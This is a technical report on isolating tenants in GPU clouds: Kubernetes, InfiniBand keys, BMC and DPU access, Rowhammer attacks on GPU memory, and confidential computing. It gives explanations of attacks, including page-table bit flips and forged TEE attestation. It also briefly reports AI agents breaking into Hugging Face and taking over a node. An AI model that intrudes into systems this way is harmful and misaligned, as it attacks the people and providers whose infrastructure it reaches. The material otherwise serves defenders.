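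The provider took several months to fix the problem, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its recommended settings. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) confirms the account and notes that the company's documentation warns against putting hostile tenants on shared nodes. The company has an obvious reason to blame the configuration, but it is right that a separate control plane protects a tenant's Kubernetes records, while only separate nodes prevent a container escape from exposing another tenant. Each tenant's nodes also need their own network.

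Giving each tenant separate nodes leaves more capacity idle than sharing nodes, but it is hard to switch between the two later. According to vCluster, the GPU cloud company CoreWeave once separated customers by namespace on shared nodes and later had to build a new Kubernetes service, which took a large team several years. CoreWeave says that every node in that service has a single tenant.

Clusters with shared nodes also need an admission policy that rejects dangerous pods before they start. The main dangers are privileged pods, which have almost all the powers of the host, and pods that can open the host's files. Kubernetes does not restrict privileged containers by default, according to the security company Trend Micro. In July 2026, the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face took over a data-processing worker and then gained access to the node it ran on, according to Hugging Face's *Security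 incident disclosure* (2026). In a later technical timeline, which Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) analyses, Hugging Face acknowledged that no admission policy rejected either kind of pod. It has since introduced stricter controls.

### Partitions and keys on InfiniBand

Many clusters use InfiniBand, a fast networking technology, to connect their GPU servers. A controller called the subnet manager configures every switch and network card over the same network that carries customers' data. Oracle, which rents out InfiniBand clusters with root access, explains that the technology assumes one trusted organisation owns all the machines. InfiniBand has no equivalent of the authentication step that Oracle's Ethernet clusters require before a server can use the backend network.

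Instead, it relies on a set of keys. These are the most important ones for separating tenants:

| Key | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Partition key (P_Key) | Which machines can communicate with one another |
| Management key (M_Key) | Changes to the settings of switches and network cards |
| Subnet administration key (SA_Key) | Sensitive requests to the subnet manager, such as requests for device identifiers |
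| Vendor-specific key (VS_Key) | NVIDIA's diagnostic tools |
| Aggregation management key (AM_Key) | Switches that combine data from several servers |

The partition key is a 16-bit number in every packet and works much like the VLAN numbers that separate groups of machines on Ethernet. It does not encrypt anything. The network card and the switch both reject packets whose key the subnet manager has not assigned to that machine.

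Every machine also belongs to a default partition, which the subnet manager uses to reach it. Membership can be full or limited, and limited members can communicate only with full members. If the subnet manager is a full member and customers' machines are limited members, it can reach all of them but they can't reach each other.

Nanos and colleagues describe two providers that got this wrong. One had created a separate partition for the testers but left them as full members of the default partition. It had also not set the subnet administration key correctly. A standard query then returned 532 hostnames and endpoints, and some of the names identified other customers. The testers stopped there, so they showed only that names were exposed. But full members of a partition can also exchange traffic, so the exposure may have been greater.

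The testers told the provider to delete the default partition key. NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* and Oracle instead recommend limited membership in the default partition, which seems more practical because the subnet manager uses that partition.

At the other provider, the testers could not get their own four nodes to communicate, but they could see 80 nodes on the wider network. Their machines were full members of both their own partition and the default one, and the provider had set no management key. A customer's report that its nodes can't communicate may therefore also be evidence of a security fault.

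At least one of these findings dates from November 2025, before the main round of tests. The provider's engineers fixed the keys by the end of that year. After SemiAnalysis reported the finding in April 2026, the provider's marketing team twice asked the firm to remove or soften the sentence about visible endpoints, arguing that it could harm the brand.

Correctly configured partitions are not enough to isolate a tenant with root access. The subnet manager assigns machines to partitions by a 64-bit hardware identifier, and Oracle found that root users can change this identifier to impersonate another customer's machine. Oracle therefore records the identifiers in the factory and gives the subnet manager a complete map of the network. If the wrong identifier appears at a port, the subnet manager disables that port without affecting the real machine.

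A hostile tenant could also impersonate the subnet manager. Oracle gives every device its own management key and changes the keys daily, whereas most operators use one key for the whole network. Before handing over a server, Oracle also locks a firewall in the network card that blocks management commands from the host. Limits on the number of requests prevent customers from overwhelming the real subnet manager.

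Smaller providers may lack the staff to design all this, and NVIDIA acknowledges that operators underuse InfiniBand's security features. In June 2026, NVIDIA introduced ready-made profiles that it estimates cut configuration time from hours or days to minutes. The Bare Metal Cloud profile sets up partitions. Secured Bare Metal Cloud adds the management keys, a list of permitted hardware identifiers and request limits, so it is the better choice when tenants have root access. A related tool checks the configuration and suggests corrections.

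### BMCs and DPUs

The BMC controls a server from outside its operating system, so a tenant who can reach another customer's BMC may be able to take over the whole server without attacking any software on it. Nanos and colleagues found BMC networks that tenants could reach. The remedy is a separate management network with no route from any customer's machine. The switches' login pages and the DPUs' management ports should also be on that network.

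DPUs are harder to protect because they sit inside the server that the tenant controls. The processor on NVIDIA's BlueField, the usual DPU in clusters that follow NVIDIA's designs, handles all the server's network traffic. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* lists the default setting for these cards as "host-trusted", which lets the server's administrator, often the customer in a GPU cloud, also manage the DPU.

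With this setting, the server has a private link, called RShim, to the DPU's processor. A root user can use it to restart the processor and install a new operating system on the card. Nanos and colleagues checked only a handful of providers for this link and found it on at least one server. A customer with such access could rewrite the firewall rules meant to contain them.

BlueField's zero-trust mode closes the link. It can also stop the server from replacing the card's firmware, taking ownership of its ports, reading its hardware counters or tracing its activity. Each restriction is a separate option, so the operator has to check that all of them are on. The server can't turn the mode on or off. According to NVIDIA's *mlxprivhost* documentation, the RShim change takes effect only after a power cycle. In this mode, customers lose some of the tools they might use to diagnose slow networks.

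BlueField cards sold as SuperNICs arrive in a mode that leaves the card's processor inactive or unused, but by default a root user on the server can switch them to DPU mode. Zero-trust mode does not work while a card is in its original mode, so the operator must lock the mode setting instead.

### Monitoring credentials

Providers usually give customers a dashboard that shows how their machines are performing. One provider in the SemiAnalysis tests used Grafana, which draws charts, on top of Prometheus, which stores the measurements. The testers' first dashboard showed another customer's machine. The provider corrected this, but the testers then found that the key behind their dashboard could read every tenant's data, so customers were separated only in what the dashboard displayed.

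The data included GPU use, project names, file system use by directory, and request counts and time to first token for vLLM services. A tenant with this key could learn how busy a rival's model was without using a GPU side channel. The customers whose data was exposed included banks, telecoms companies, research institutions and a national intelligence agency.

To prevent this, the database itself must enforce the separation and give each tenant a key that returns only that tenant's records. Providers should also keep their internal monitoring separate from the system that customers use, and employees should need a customer's permission to read that customer's logs. Storage needs the same care, because Nanos and colleagues also found servers that did not properly enforce which tenants could open which volumes.

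### Returning a machine to service

When a customer leaves, a provider may wipe the server's disks and reinstall the operating system before renting the machine to someone else. These steps do not clean the DPU, which keeps its operating system and firmware in its own storage. A departing customer with access through RShim could leave altered software on the card, where it would handle the next customer's traffic. Nanos and colleagues do not report finding a tampered card, but NVIDIA's documentation describes how a server can install software on its DPU through RShim.

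The order of the cleaning matters. In DPU mode, the server's network traffic passes through the card, so a compromised card could interfere with an operating system that the server downloads. A safe sequence works from the management hardware inwards:

1. Remove the server from the old tenant's partition, networks, cluster and storage, and cancel every credential that the tenant or its software could have read.
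2. Working from the management network, reset the BMC's accounts and settings and reinstall its firmware from a source that the operator has verified.
3. Reinstall the DPU's operating system and firmware, turn on every zero-trust restriction and cut the power so that the changes take effect.
4. Erase the local disks and install the host's operating system from a clean image with current versions of the driver and Container Toolkit.
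5. Compare the hardware identifiers of the network cards with the inventory, and investigate any difference.
6. Add the server to the new tenant's partition and networks, and run the checks below from an account with a tenant's rights.

Providers earn nothing from the server while this happens, so they have a reason to skip steps. Automation shortens the delay and makes skipping steps less tempting. Nanos and colleagues link recycled machines to providers that had not automated firmware and operating system installation.

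### An acceptance checklist for customers

A customer can run most of the following checks before moving real data to a cluster. The customer should first get the provider's written permission and ask for a second test account, so it can try to cross the boundary between tenants without touching anyone else's systems. If another customer's name or data appears, the customer should stop testing and report it. SemiAnalysis offers a free tool that automates the version checks, but it covers only a small part of the list.

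Settings can differ between machines, so the customer should test several nodes and repeat the checks after major maintenance. No test from inside the server can prove that the provider cleaned the DPU, so the customer has to ask for the provider's records.

| Check | Acceptable result |
|---|---|
| Compare the GPU driver, Container Toolkit, Docker, runc and network firmware with current security bulletins | Every version meets the minimum; the Container Toolkit is at least 1.17.8 |
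| Ask what separates containers that belong to different customers | Separate virtual machines or separate physical servers |
| List the namespaces, nodes and pods that the account can see | Only the customer's own appear |
| On a cluster with shared nodes, try to start a harmless privileged pod | The cluster rejects it |
| Try to connect from one test account's pods and servers to the other's | Every connection fails |
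| Try to reach the kubelet on the customer's own nodes from the internet | No reply |
| Read the InfiniBand partition table on each server | Full membership of the customer's partition and limited membership of the default one |
| Run standard InfiniBand discovery tools | The customer's own nodes can communicate, and no other customer's machines are visible |
| Try to reach the management addresses that the provider has listed for the test | No BMC, switch or DPU replies |
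| Look for an RShim device on the server and read the DPU's mode | No device, and a read-only setting that indicates zero-trust mode |
| Query the monitoring database directly with the key behind the dashboard | Only the customer's own records |
| List the storage volumes, then try to open the second test account's volume | No other customer's volumes appear, and the attempt fails |
| Look for login keys that belong to the provider | Each has a stated purpose, and none opens every server in the cluster |
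| Ask for the record of the server's last change of tenant | Dated entries for the BMC, DPU, disks and operating system |

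## Preventing tenants from corrupting GPU memory

All the boundaries described so far depend on memory keeping the values that software writes to it. Rowhammer undermines this, because one program's memory accesses can flip bits that belong to another program or to the GPU driver. Researchers discovered the problem in ordinary computer memory more than a decade ago and first demonstrated it on a discrete NVIDIA graphics card in 2025. The discrete NVIDIA cards on which they have flipped bits so far all use GDDR6 memory. Most are workstation models, but some cloud providers also rent them out.

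### How hammering flips bits

DRAM, the type of memory in GDDR and HBM, stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. The cells form rows, and reading any part of a row activates all of it. Each activation makes a little charge leak from the neighbouring rows. Charge also leaks on its own, so the memory refreshes every row, at least once every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6. If a program activates a row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row flips. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested four workstation cards and found that the weakest bits flipped after 12,300 to 15,800 activations.

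Modern memory chips defend against this with target row refresh, which samples the rows that programs activate and gives the neighbours of the most active ones an extra refresh. But the sampler in this GDDR6 memory tracks only 16 rows, so an attacker can fill it with decoy rows and keep hammering the row that corrupts its neighbours.

### Why page tables matter more than weights

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), the first attack on a GPU, damaged model weights. It flipped eight bits in four banks (separately controlled sections of a memory chip) of an RTX A6000. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number with a five-bit exponent. Changing the top exponent bit from zero to one multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, so 0.05 becomes about 3,277. One such flip in each of five image-recognition models cut their accuracy by 56% to 80%.

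A bit flip in a GPU page table can do more damage than one in a model's weights, which harms only that model and which the operator can repair by reloading the file. A page-table entry controls which physical memory a program can reach. If a bit flips in the address part of an attacker's own entry, the entry points to a different physical page. The attacker can arrange for that page to hold more of its page table, which lets its program rewrite its own entries to reach any page on the GPU, including other tenants' data.

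In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues used this access to steal secret keys from NVIDIA's cuPQC cryptography library and to copy a language model's weights. They also changed one instruction in a math library that many models use, which reduced the accuracy of image models from as much as 80% to zero. The weights were intact, so checking them would not have revealed the cause.

They then gained root access to the host by corrupting data that the GPU can write and that the driver, which runs on the CPU, trusts. The attack worked even with the IOMMU turned on. This hardware limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach, but it has to allow access to the data that the GPU and the driver share. An affected card is therefore a risk even on a single-tenant machine if the tenant runs code it doesn't trust.

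### From GPUHammer to GPUThor

Two other teams published similar attacks in 2026. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) hammered the rows on both sides of a target, which produced many more flips. *GeForge* (Wan) describes an attack on the page directory, one level above the page table, that needs only one flip to gain access to GPU memory. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report that GeForge flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an RTX A6000. GDDRHammer and GeForge could also take over the host, but only with the IOMMU off.

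All these attacks activated the damaging row about as often as each decoy. Repeating requests for the damaging row did not help, because the GPU merges repeated requests into one activation. GPUThor introduced a form of request that the GPU does not merge. It also showed that target row refresh acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, which leaves plenty of time to concentrate on the damaging row. Using both findings, the GPUThor attack activated that row 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did.

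| Attack | GPU | Flips per GB | ECC | Demonstrated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | Off | Accuracy of image models cut by 56–80% |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 | Off | Control of GPU memory; root on the host with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | Off | Stolen keys and weights; root on the host with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 | Off | Control of the host's memory with the IOMMU off |
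| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 | Off | Privilege escalation in 1.2 minutes |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 | Off | Privilege escalation in 1.2 minutes |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 | Off | Privilege escalation in 1.1 minutes |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 | Off | Privilege escalation in 0.6 minutes |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | Not reported | On | Repeated crashes; root on the host |

The rates per gigabyte are estimates from a few banks. The A5000 figure, for instance, comes from four banks that hold a quarter of a gigabyte. An operator also can't infer how vulnerable one card is from tests of another. The older GPUHammer method flipped 658 bits on the A5000 but only 19 to 23 on each of the other three cards.

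### What ECC can correct

Error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data. When the GPU reads the data, it recalculates the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. The workstation cards use a type called single-error-correct, double-error-detect. NVIDIA has not published the design, but Lin and colleagues inferred that one check byte protects each 16 bytes of data. (A strict code of this type needs nine check bits for 16 bytes, so the real design probably differs in some detail.)

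Suppose those 16 bytes hold eight model weights.

| Bits flipped | What ECC does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | The mismatch identifies the wrong bit, and ECC flips it back | The program reads the correct weights |
| Two | The mismatch shows an error but not its location | The GPU reports an uncorrectable error, and the driver stops every program on the card |
| Three | The mismatch can look like a single flip in a fourth, correct bit, which ECC then "corrects" | Four bits are wrong, and the program carries on |

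The last result is silent data corruption. The GPU even counts it as a successful correction.

### Why ECC is no longer enough

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA told customers in July 2025 that turning on ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem", as quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). The advice was reasonable at the time because ECC stopped every attack before GPUThor. Those attacks flipped so few bits that two flips almost never fell within the same 16 bytes.

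GPUThor flips so many bits that some land close together. With ECC off, the researchers found 387 places on the four cards where two bits had flipped within 16 bytes, and two places where three had. The A5000 had 306 of the pairs and both triples. The researchers then turned ECC on for the A6000 and hammered four banks, which caused 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption.

The silent corruption never crashed the program, so the researchers could use the GPUBreach method to take over the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on.

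The driver stops everything after an uncorrectable error, which should make these errors safer, but stopping takes about 10 milliseconds, and until then programs on the GPU can still use the corrupted data. If that data is a page-table entry, the attacker can access memory it should not. Lin and colleagues prepared the memory in advance so that the remaining steps of the attack took less than a millisecond. They gained root access before the GPU stopped and kept it afterwards. This version worked only with the IOMMU off, which they describe as a common default on Ubuntu, and it assumed the attacker had already learned a particular memory address through a side channel.

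These results are strong evidence that ECC can fail, but they don't show that it fails quickly on every card. The researchers tested ECC only on the A6000, which they owned, because the cloud provider that supplied the other three cards did not let them turn it on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) incorrectly reports root access with ECC on for all four. Finding suitable bits on the A6000 took about four days, and the final attack took under two minutes. The version of the attack that worked with the IOMMU on depended on the only silent corruption they found.

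### How much service a tenant could deny

Crashing the card is much easier than taking it over. If hammering causes one uncorrectable error per hour of operation, as on the A6000, and each recovery takes 20 minutes, the GPU is down for 20 minutes out of every 80, or 25% of the time. That amounts to 18 crashes and six hours of downtime a day. Using the exact error rate and a recovery time of 18 minutes, Lin and colleagues calculated a 22.7% loss of availability.

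The calculation assumes that the attacker starts again as soon as the GPU recovers, that the error rate stays constant and that the operator does not intervene. It leaves out the time to reload a model and the answers that users lose in each crash. The error rate may also be higher than a real attack would achieve. The GPU normally replaces a damaged row with a spare after an uncorrectable error, but the researchers reprogrammed the card to prevent this, which an ordinary tenant could not do.

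The result also depends heavily on the card. Lin and colleagues estimate that an A5000 would have an error every 20 minutes, which would halve its availability. Early press reports, based on a single memory bank, gave one error every two hours for the A6000. At that rate, its availability would fall by about 14%.

### Server GPUs and newer memory

No published attack has flipped bits in the HBM of a server GPU. The GPUHammer project's website reports no flips on an A100, which uses HBM. GPUThor caused none on an A30, another server card with HBM, or on several GDDR cards, including the A10, L4 and L40. According to CyberInsider (2026), NVIDIA also saw no flips on the GDDR6X and HBM2e devices it tested with the same patterns.

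These results are encouraging, but they don't rule out an attack designed for HBM. Lin and colleagues developed their patterns for one generation of GDDR6 cards and tried them on 1 GB of memory on each of the other cards. Laboratory tests with specialised equipment have flipped bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations.

According to the GPUThor paper, the A100's ECC would also miss some triple flips, but an attacker would first have to cause those flips, and nobody has shown how. Some press coverage goes further than the paper and suggests that GPUThor could take over an A100. None of the cards listed as tested in the paper use GDDR7, so operators should not assume that newer cards such as the RTX PRO 6000 are safe. HBM3 and GDDR7 add error correction inside the memory chip, but attacks on DDR5 computer memory have defeated a similar feature.

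### NVIDIA's new advice and the response from clouds

OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power for research, summarises NVIDIA's security notice of 21 August 2026 for the people who run its machines. A driver update alone does not fix the problem. NVIDIA now recommends using ECC together with the IOMMU, monitoring errors and reviewing which tenants share a GPU. It also suggests data centre products where customers need more assurance.

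NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the demonstrated route to the host. "Limit" is more accurate, because GPUBreach and the silent corruption in GPUThor both led to root access with the IOMMU on. The evidence supports NVIDIA's recommendation of its more expensive products, although the company has an obvious interest in selling them. Researchers have not flipped bits on the products that use HBM, and NVIDIA's server cards from the A100 onwards can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it.

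The researchers told Google, Microsoft and Amazon about GPUBreach and GPUThor before publication. The only cloud company response they describe is a $600 bounty from Google for GPUBreach. They also found two providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. Amazon and Google let customers turn ECC off from inside a virtual machine, according to the GPUHammer paper. Customers should therefore ask which card they will get and check its ECC setting themselves. Operators should check the setting each time a card goes to a new customer.

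### What operators can still do

The best protection is to stop sharing the affected cards, the RTX 3060 and the four workstation cards, between tenants who don't trust one another. This is also a sensible precaution for other GDDR6 cards until somebody has tested them thoroughly. A single tenant's code can still attack the host, so the operator should assign the whole card to a virtual machine and turn on the IOMMU. A successful attacker should then get root access only inside that virtual machine.

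ECC is still worth having. It reduces speed by up to 10% and memory by 6.25%, which is 3 GB on a 48 GB card. But the A6000 attack, which takes about a minute without ECC, takes days of preparation with it, so the operator has time to notice.

Corrected errors are the best early warning because single flips are far more common than pairs close enough together to defeat correction. With ECC off, the A6000 produced about 57,000 flips but only 53 pairs within the same 16 bytes. The four-day search for exploitable bits causes many corrected errors but avoids uncorrectable ones, so monitoring only for crashes would miss it. Operators should record corrected error counts for each card, along with the tenant using it, and investigate any sudden rise early, because the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Hiding the counter from tenants would not stop an attacker, who can also detect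 a correction from the program's longer running time (7.6 milliseconds instead of 4.5 in one test).

An uncorrectable error on an affected card is a reason to suspend the tenant's work, save the logs and take the card out of service. The GPU permanently retires the damaged row, but each bank has only eight spares. A ninth error in a bank sets a failure flag that makes the card eligible for replacement under NVIDIA's returns policy. The A6000 reached this point within 18 hours. Errors in that bank then recur in the same place after every reset, which makes them easier to exploit, so a card with this flag should never go back into shared use.

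Operators should assume that attackers have the tools, because the researchers planned to release their code on 15 November 2026. A full fix needs new hardware, such as ECC that corrects several bit flips at once or memory that counts how often each row is activated. Buyers of new GPUs can ask whether the memory has either feature.

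## Using confidential computing to keep the operator out

None of the defences described so far protects a customer from the company that runs the machines. Confidential computing aims to provide that protection by running the virtual machine and its GPU as a trusted execution environment (TEE). The customer uses attestation, a signed hardware report of the machine's software and configuration, to check that the protection is on.

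Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, would remove the need to trust the hardware. But *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports an overhead of up to 10,000 times, which makes it far too slow for language models.

### A confidential session, step by step

The protection starts with the CPU. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP both create confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the host never receives. NVIDIA extended the idea to GPUs with the H100, which needs one of these CPU technologies to work. A session runs as follows:

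1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. Firmware signed by NVIDIA wipes the GPU's memory and sets up a firewall against the host. The customer must trust NVIDIA's chip and firmware, but doesn't have to take the operator's word that the mode is on, because step 4 checks it.
2. The operator starts the confidential virtual machine, and the CPU measures the software by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The customer must trust Intel or AMD to have built this correctly.
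3. The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU agree on secret session keys. The customer now also relies on the driver.
4. A verifier checks signed reports from the CPU and the GPU. The customer must trust whoever runs the verifier, which can be NVIDIA's online service or the customer's own software.
5. A key service outside the operator's control releases the key to the model weights, but only if both reports pass. The model's owner must trust the people who run this service and set its rules.
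6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with a session key and puts them in a bounce buffer, an area of main memory that the GPU can reach. The GPU copies them into its own memory and decrypts them there.
7. The user's software checks the reports and encrypts each prompt with a key that only the virtual machine can use. The user must trust all the code inside, including the serving engine.
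8. When the session ends, a reset deletes the GPU's keys and wipes its memory.

A confidential service has to keep the user's prompts encrypted through the gateway until they reach the protected virtual machine, or run the gateway in a TEE as well. Otherwise the operator can read the prompts at the gateway.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026) traces the GPU's part of step 4 on an H100. Each GPU leaves the factory with a unique secret, which it combines with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its report. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from that key to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of the final certificate, so a tampered driver can't supply a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of the others have been revoked. The verifier then compares the report's 64 measurements with the values that NVIDIA publishes for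 each driver and firmware version, and fails the GPU if any don't match.

The researchers also tested the firewall by reading all 4.2 million register locations that the host can address. With confidential mode on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. NVIDIA has not published what those registers do.

### What Hopper and Blackwell encrypt

| Data | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
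|---|---|---|
| Between CPU and GPU, over PCIe | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted, through bounce buffers, with a faster hardware method planned |
| Between GPUs, over NVLink | Not encrypted | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs |
| In GPU memory | Not encrypted | Encryption not listed among the protections |

According to NVIDIA, the H100's memory, which sits in the same package as the processor, "is considered secure against everyday physical attack tools and is not encrypted". Some accounts overstate the protection of GPU memory, including *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), which states that data stays encrypted there.

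NVIDIA's documentation is less explicit about the B200. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes encryption for PCIe and NVLink but not for memory. It mentions in passing keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which may have caused some of the confusion, but this can't be literally true of the H100, which the paper also covers. Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) state that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell server card encrypts traffic to its memory chips, but do not say this about the B200. The difference makes sense because the RTX card's memory is outside the GPU package, where a probe could reach the wiring.

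Without memory encryption, the GPU relies on the firewall to keep the host out of its memory. To bypass the firewall physically, an attacker has to open the package and probe the connections inside, which Gu and colleagues say carries a high risk of destroying the chip. NVIDIA does not claim to stop such attacks.

A more practical weakness is that Hopper GPUs do not encrypt NVLink traffic. To run a model across eight H100s, an operator uses a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives all eight GPUs and their four switches to one virtual machine. No other tenant is on those links, but anyone who taps them can read the traffic. Blackwell has dedicated circuits for NVLink encryption. NVIDIA's August 2025 release still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine, but a user later confirmed that eight B200s were working with full encryption on driver 590, in the NVIDIA developer forum thread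 *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* For the next generation, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection across a whole rack of 72 Rubin GPUs.

The planned hardware method for PCIe would let the GPU access the virtual machine's memory directly, without bounce buffers. Gu and colleagues report that neither generation supported it as of driver 590. Linux gained initial, partial support only in February 2026.

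### What the protection costs

Published throughput losses range from almost nothing to 39%. The figures below come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026), except those credited to Chrapek and colleagues or to Asad and Grunseid.

| Source | GPUs | Model | Workload | Throughput lost |
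|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama 2 7B | Various batch and input sizes | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral 7B | 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B | 4–256 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in and 1,024 out | 2.0–7.5% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B | 4–256 requests at once, 8,192 tokens in and 1,024 out | 1.0–3.6% |
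| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 2.8–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in and 256 out | 14.4% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B | 16–64 requests at once, standard SGLang | 34–39% |
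| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | 1–32 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in and 256 out, patched SGLang | Under 1% |

Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower, confidential-mode figure. The table instead gives the drop as a percentage of the normal-mode figure.

Their latency results also need careful interpretation. Average time to first token rose by 21.8% for Mistral and 27.8% for Qwen, but Mistral already took about 280 seconds in normal mode. Most of that time was queueing, because the test sent ten requests per second to a machine that could complete about 1.5. The same team also ran a test with a fixed number of requests in progress, which is closer to a well-run service. In that test, Mistral's typical total response time rose by 12% to 16%. The Qwen model reached its maximum throughput at 32 simultaneous requests instead of about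 40, so an operator who tests only at light load could buy too few GPUs.

On Blackwell, NVIDIA found that each token after the first took 0.9% to 8.1% longer with confidential computing on. NVIDIA published no figures for time to first token, but Asad and Grunseid found that it rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds in their worst case, which was standard SGLang with 64 simultaneous requests.

The low overhead figures for Blackwell come from NVIDIA and from Asad and Grunseid, two employees of Confidential.ai, and both companies have a commercial interest in low overhead. Only two of NVIDIA's 14 throughput measurements reach its headline figure of 98% of normal performance. Still, the two sets of tests broadly agree, and Asad and Grunseid published their bad results along with the good ones. Both teams used patched versions of SGLang for their best figures, so an operator who installs a standard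 version should expect worse performance.

### Why the overhead varies

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. It adds delay when the GPU exchanges data or commands with something else, so the overhead depends on how often these exchanges occur.

Encryption adds about 12 microseconds each time the CPU submits work to the GPU. When Asad and Grunseid ran a nine-billion-parameter model on vLLM with eight requests in the batch, each decoding step needed about 185 submissions, which added roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. A larger batch makes each step longer but adds few submissions, so the percentage slowdown is smaller. Operators can also reduce the overhead with CUDA graphs, which record a series of GPU operations and replay them with one submission. In a synthetic test, recording the whole step cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

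The 34–39% loss on standard SGLang has a different cause. SGLang normally starts the next decoding step while it copies the previous step's tokens back to the CPU. In confidential mode it has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. The patches move the copy to a separate worker so that the GPU can continue. As of June 2026, the main serving engines did not include this change as standard.

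With several GPUs, NVLink encryption adds further overhead. It reduces bandwidth by 10% to 18%, and small messages take about four times as long to arrive. The performance loss is greatest under tensor parallelism, which splits every layer of the model across GPUs that must then combine their results. Prefill sends the most data between GPUs, and a long answer spreads that overhead over many decoding steps that each add little. This is why the loss for MiniMax-M2.7 was so much higher with 256-token answers. Using four GPUs instead of eight roughly halved the loss and kept 94% of the throughput.

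Transfers between the CPU and GPU also slow from about 52 GB per second to between 3.5 and 10 GB per second in different tests. This matters little once the weights and KV cache are in GPU memory, but it makes main memory a poor place to store the KV cache. Confidential mode also blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, which makes it harder to run prefill and decoding on separate servers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this effect.

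An operator should therefore test its own requests with confidential mode on and off, using the same engine version. For a single H100, Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15% to 25% spare capacity. Small models may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues kept throughput losses under 10% on Intel CPUs with TEEs, and found that these CPUs can cost less than a confidential H100 for some workloads.

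### TEE.fail

Confidential computing depends on nobody tampering with the server's memory hardware. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2025) showed that an attacker can tamper with it cheaply.

The attack exploits a trade-off in server TEEs between the strength of encryption and the amount of memory protected. Intel's earlier design for personal computers used stronger encryption but covered at most 512 MB of memory. To protect up to 1 TB, Intel moved to deterministic encryption, in which the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An observer can't decrypt that result but can recognise it when it reappears, and can gradually build a dictionary that links encrypted results to known values.

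The attacker needs an interposer, a circuit board that sits between a memory module and the server and copies the signals passing through. Earlier work put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which an operator already has.

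The researchers used this equipment to watch an Intel program that certifies the machine's attestation reports, and recovered the program's secret key from a single signing operation. The machine had current firmware, and Intel's checks rated it as fully trusted. With the key, they could sign false reports that any verifier would accept as coming from a genuine, protected Intel machine. AMD's newest servers were also vulnerable. The team extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor, despite a recent AMD feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software.

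The GPU's report did not stop the deception because it proves only that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is in confidential mode somewhere, not that the GPU belongs to the customer's virtual machine. That link depends on trustworthy software in the virtual machine, and the CPU's report is supposed to show that the software can be trusted. Once the researchers could forge the CPU's report, they took a GPU report from a different computer and presented it as their own.

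They tried this on dstack, a toolkit from the blockchain company Phala Network that runs ordinary containers inside TDX. One application they tested, a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while the workload ran without TEE protection, so an outsider who checked both reports would have seen nothing wrong.

### What this means for a customer who distrusts the operator

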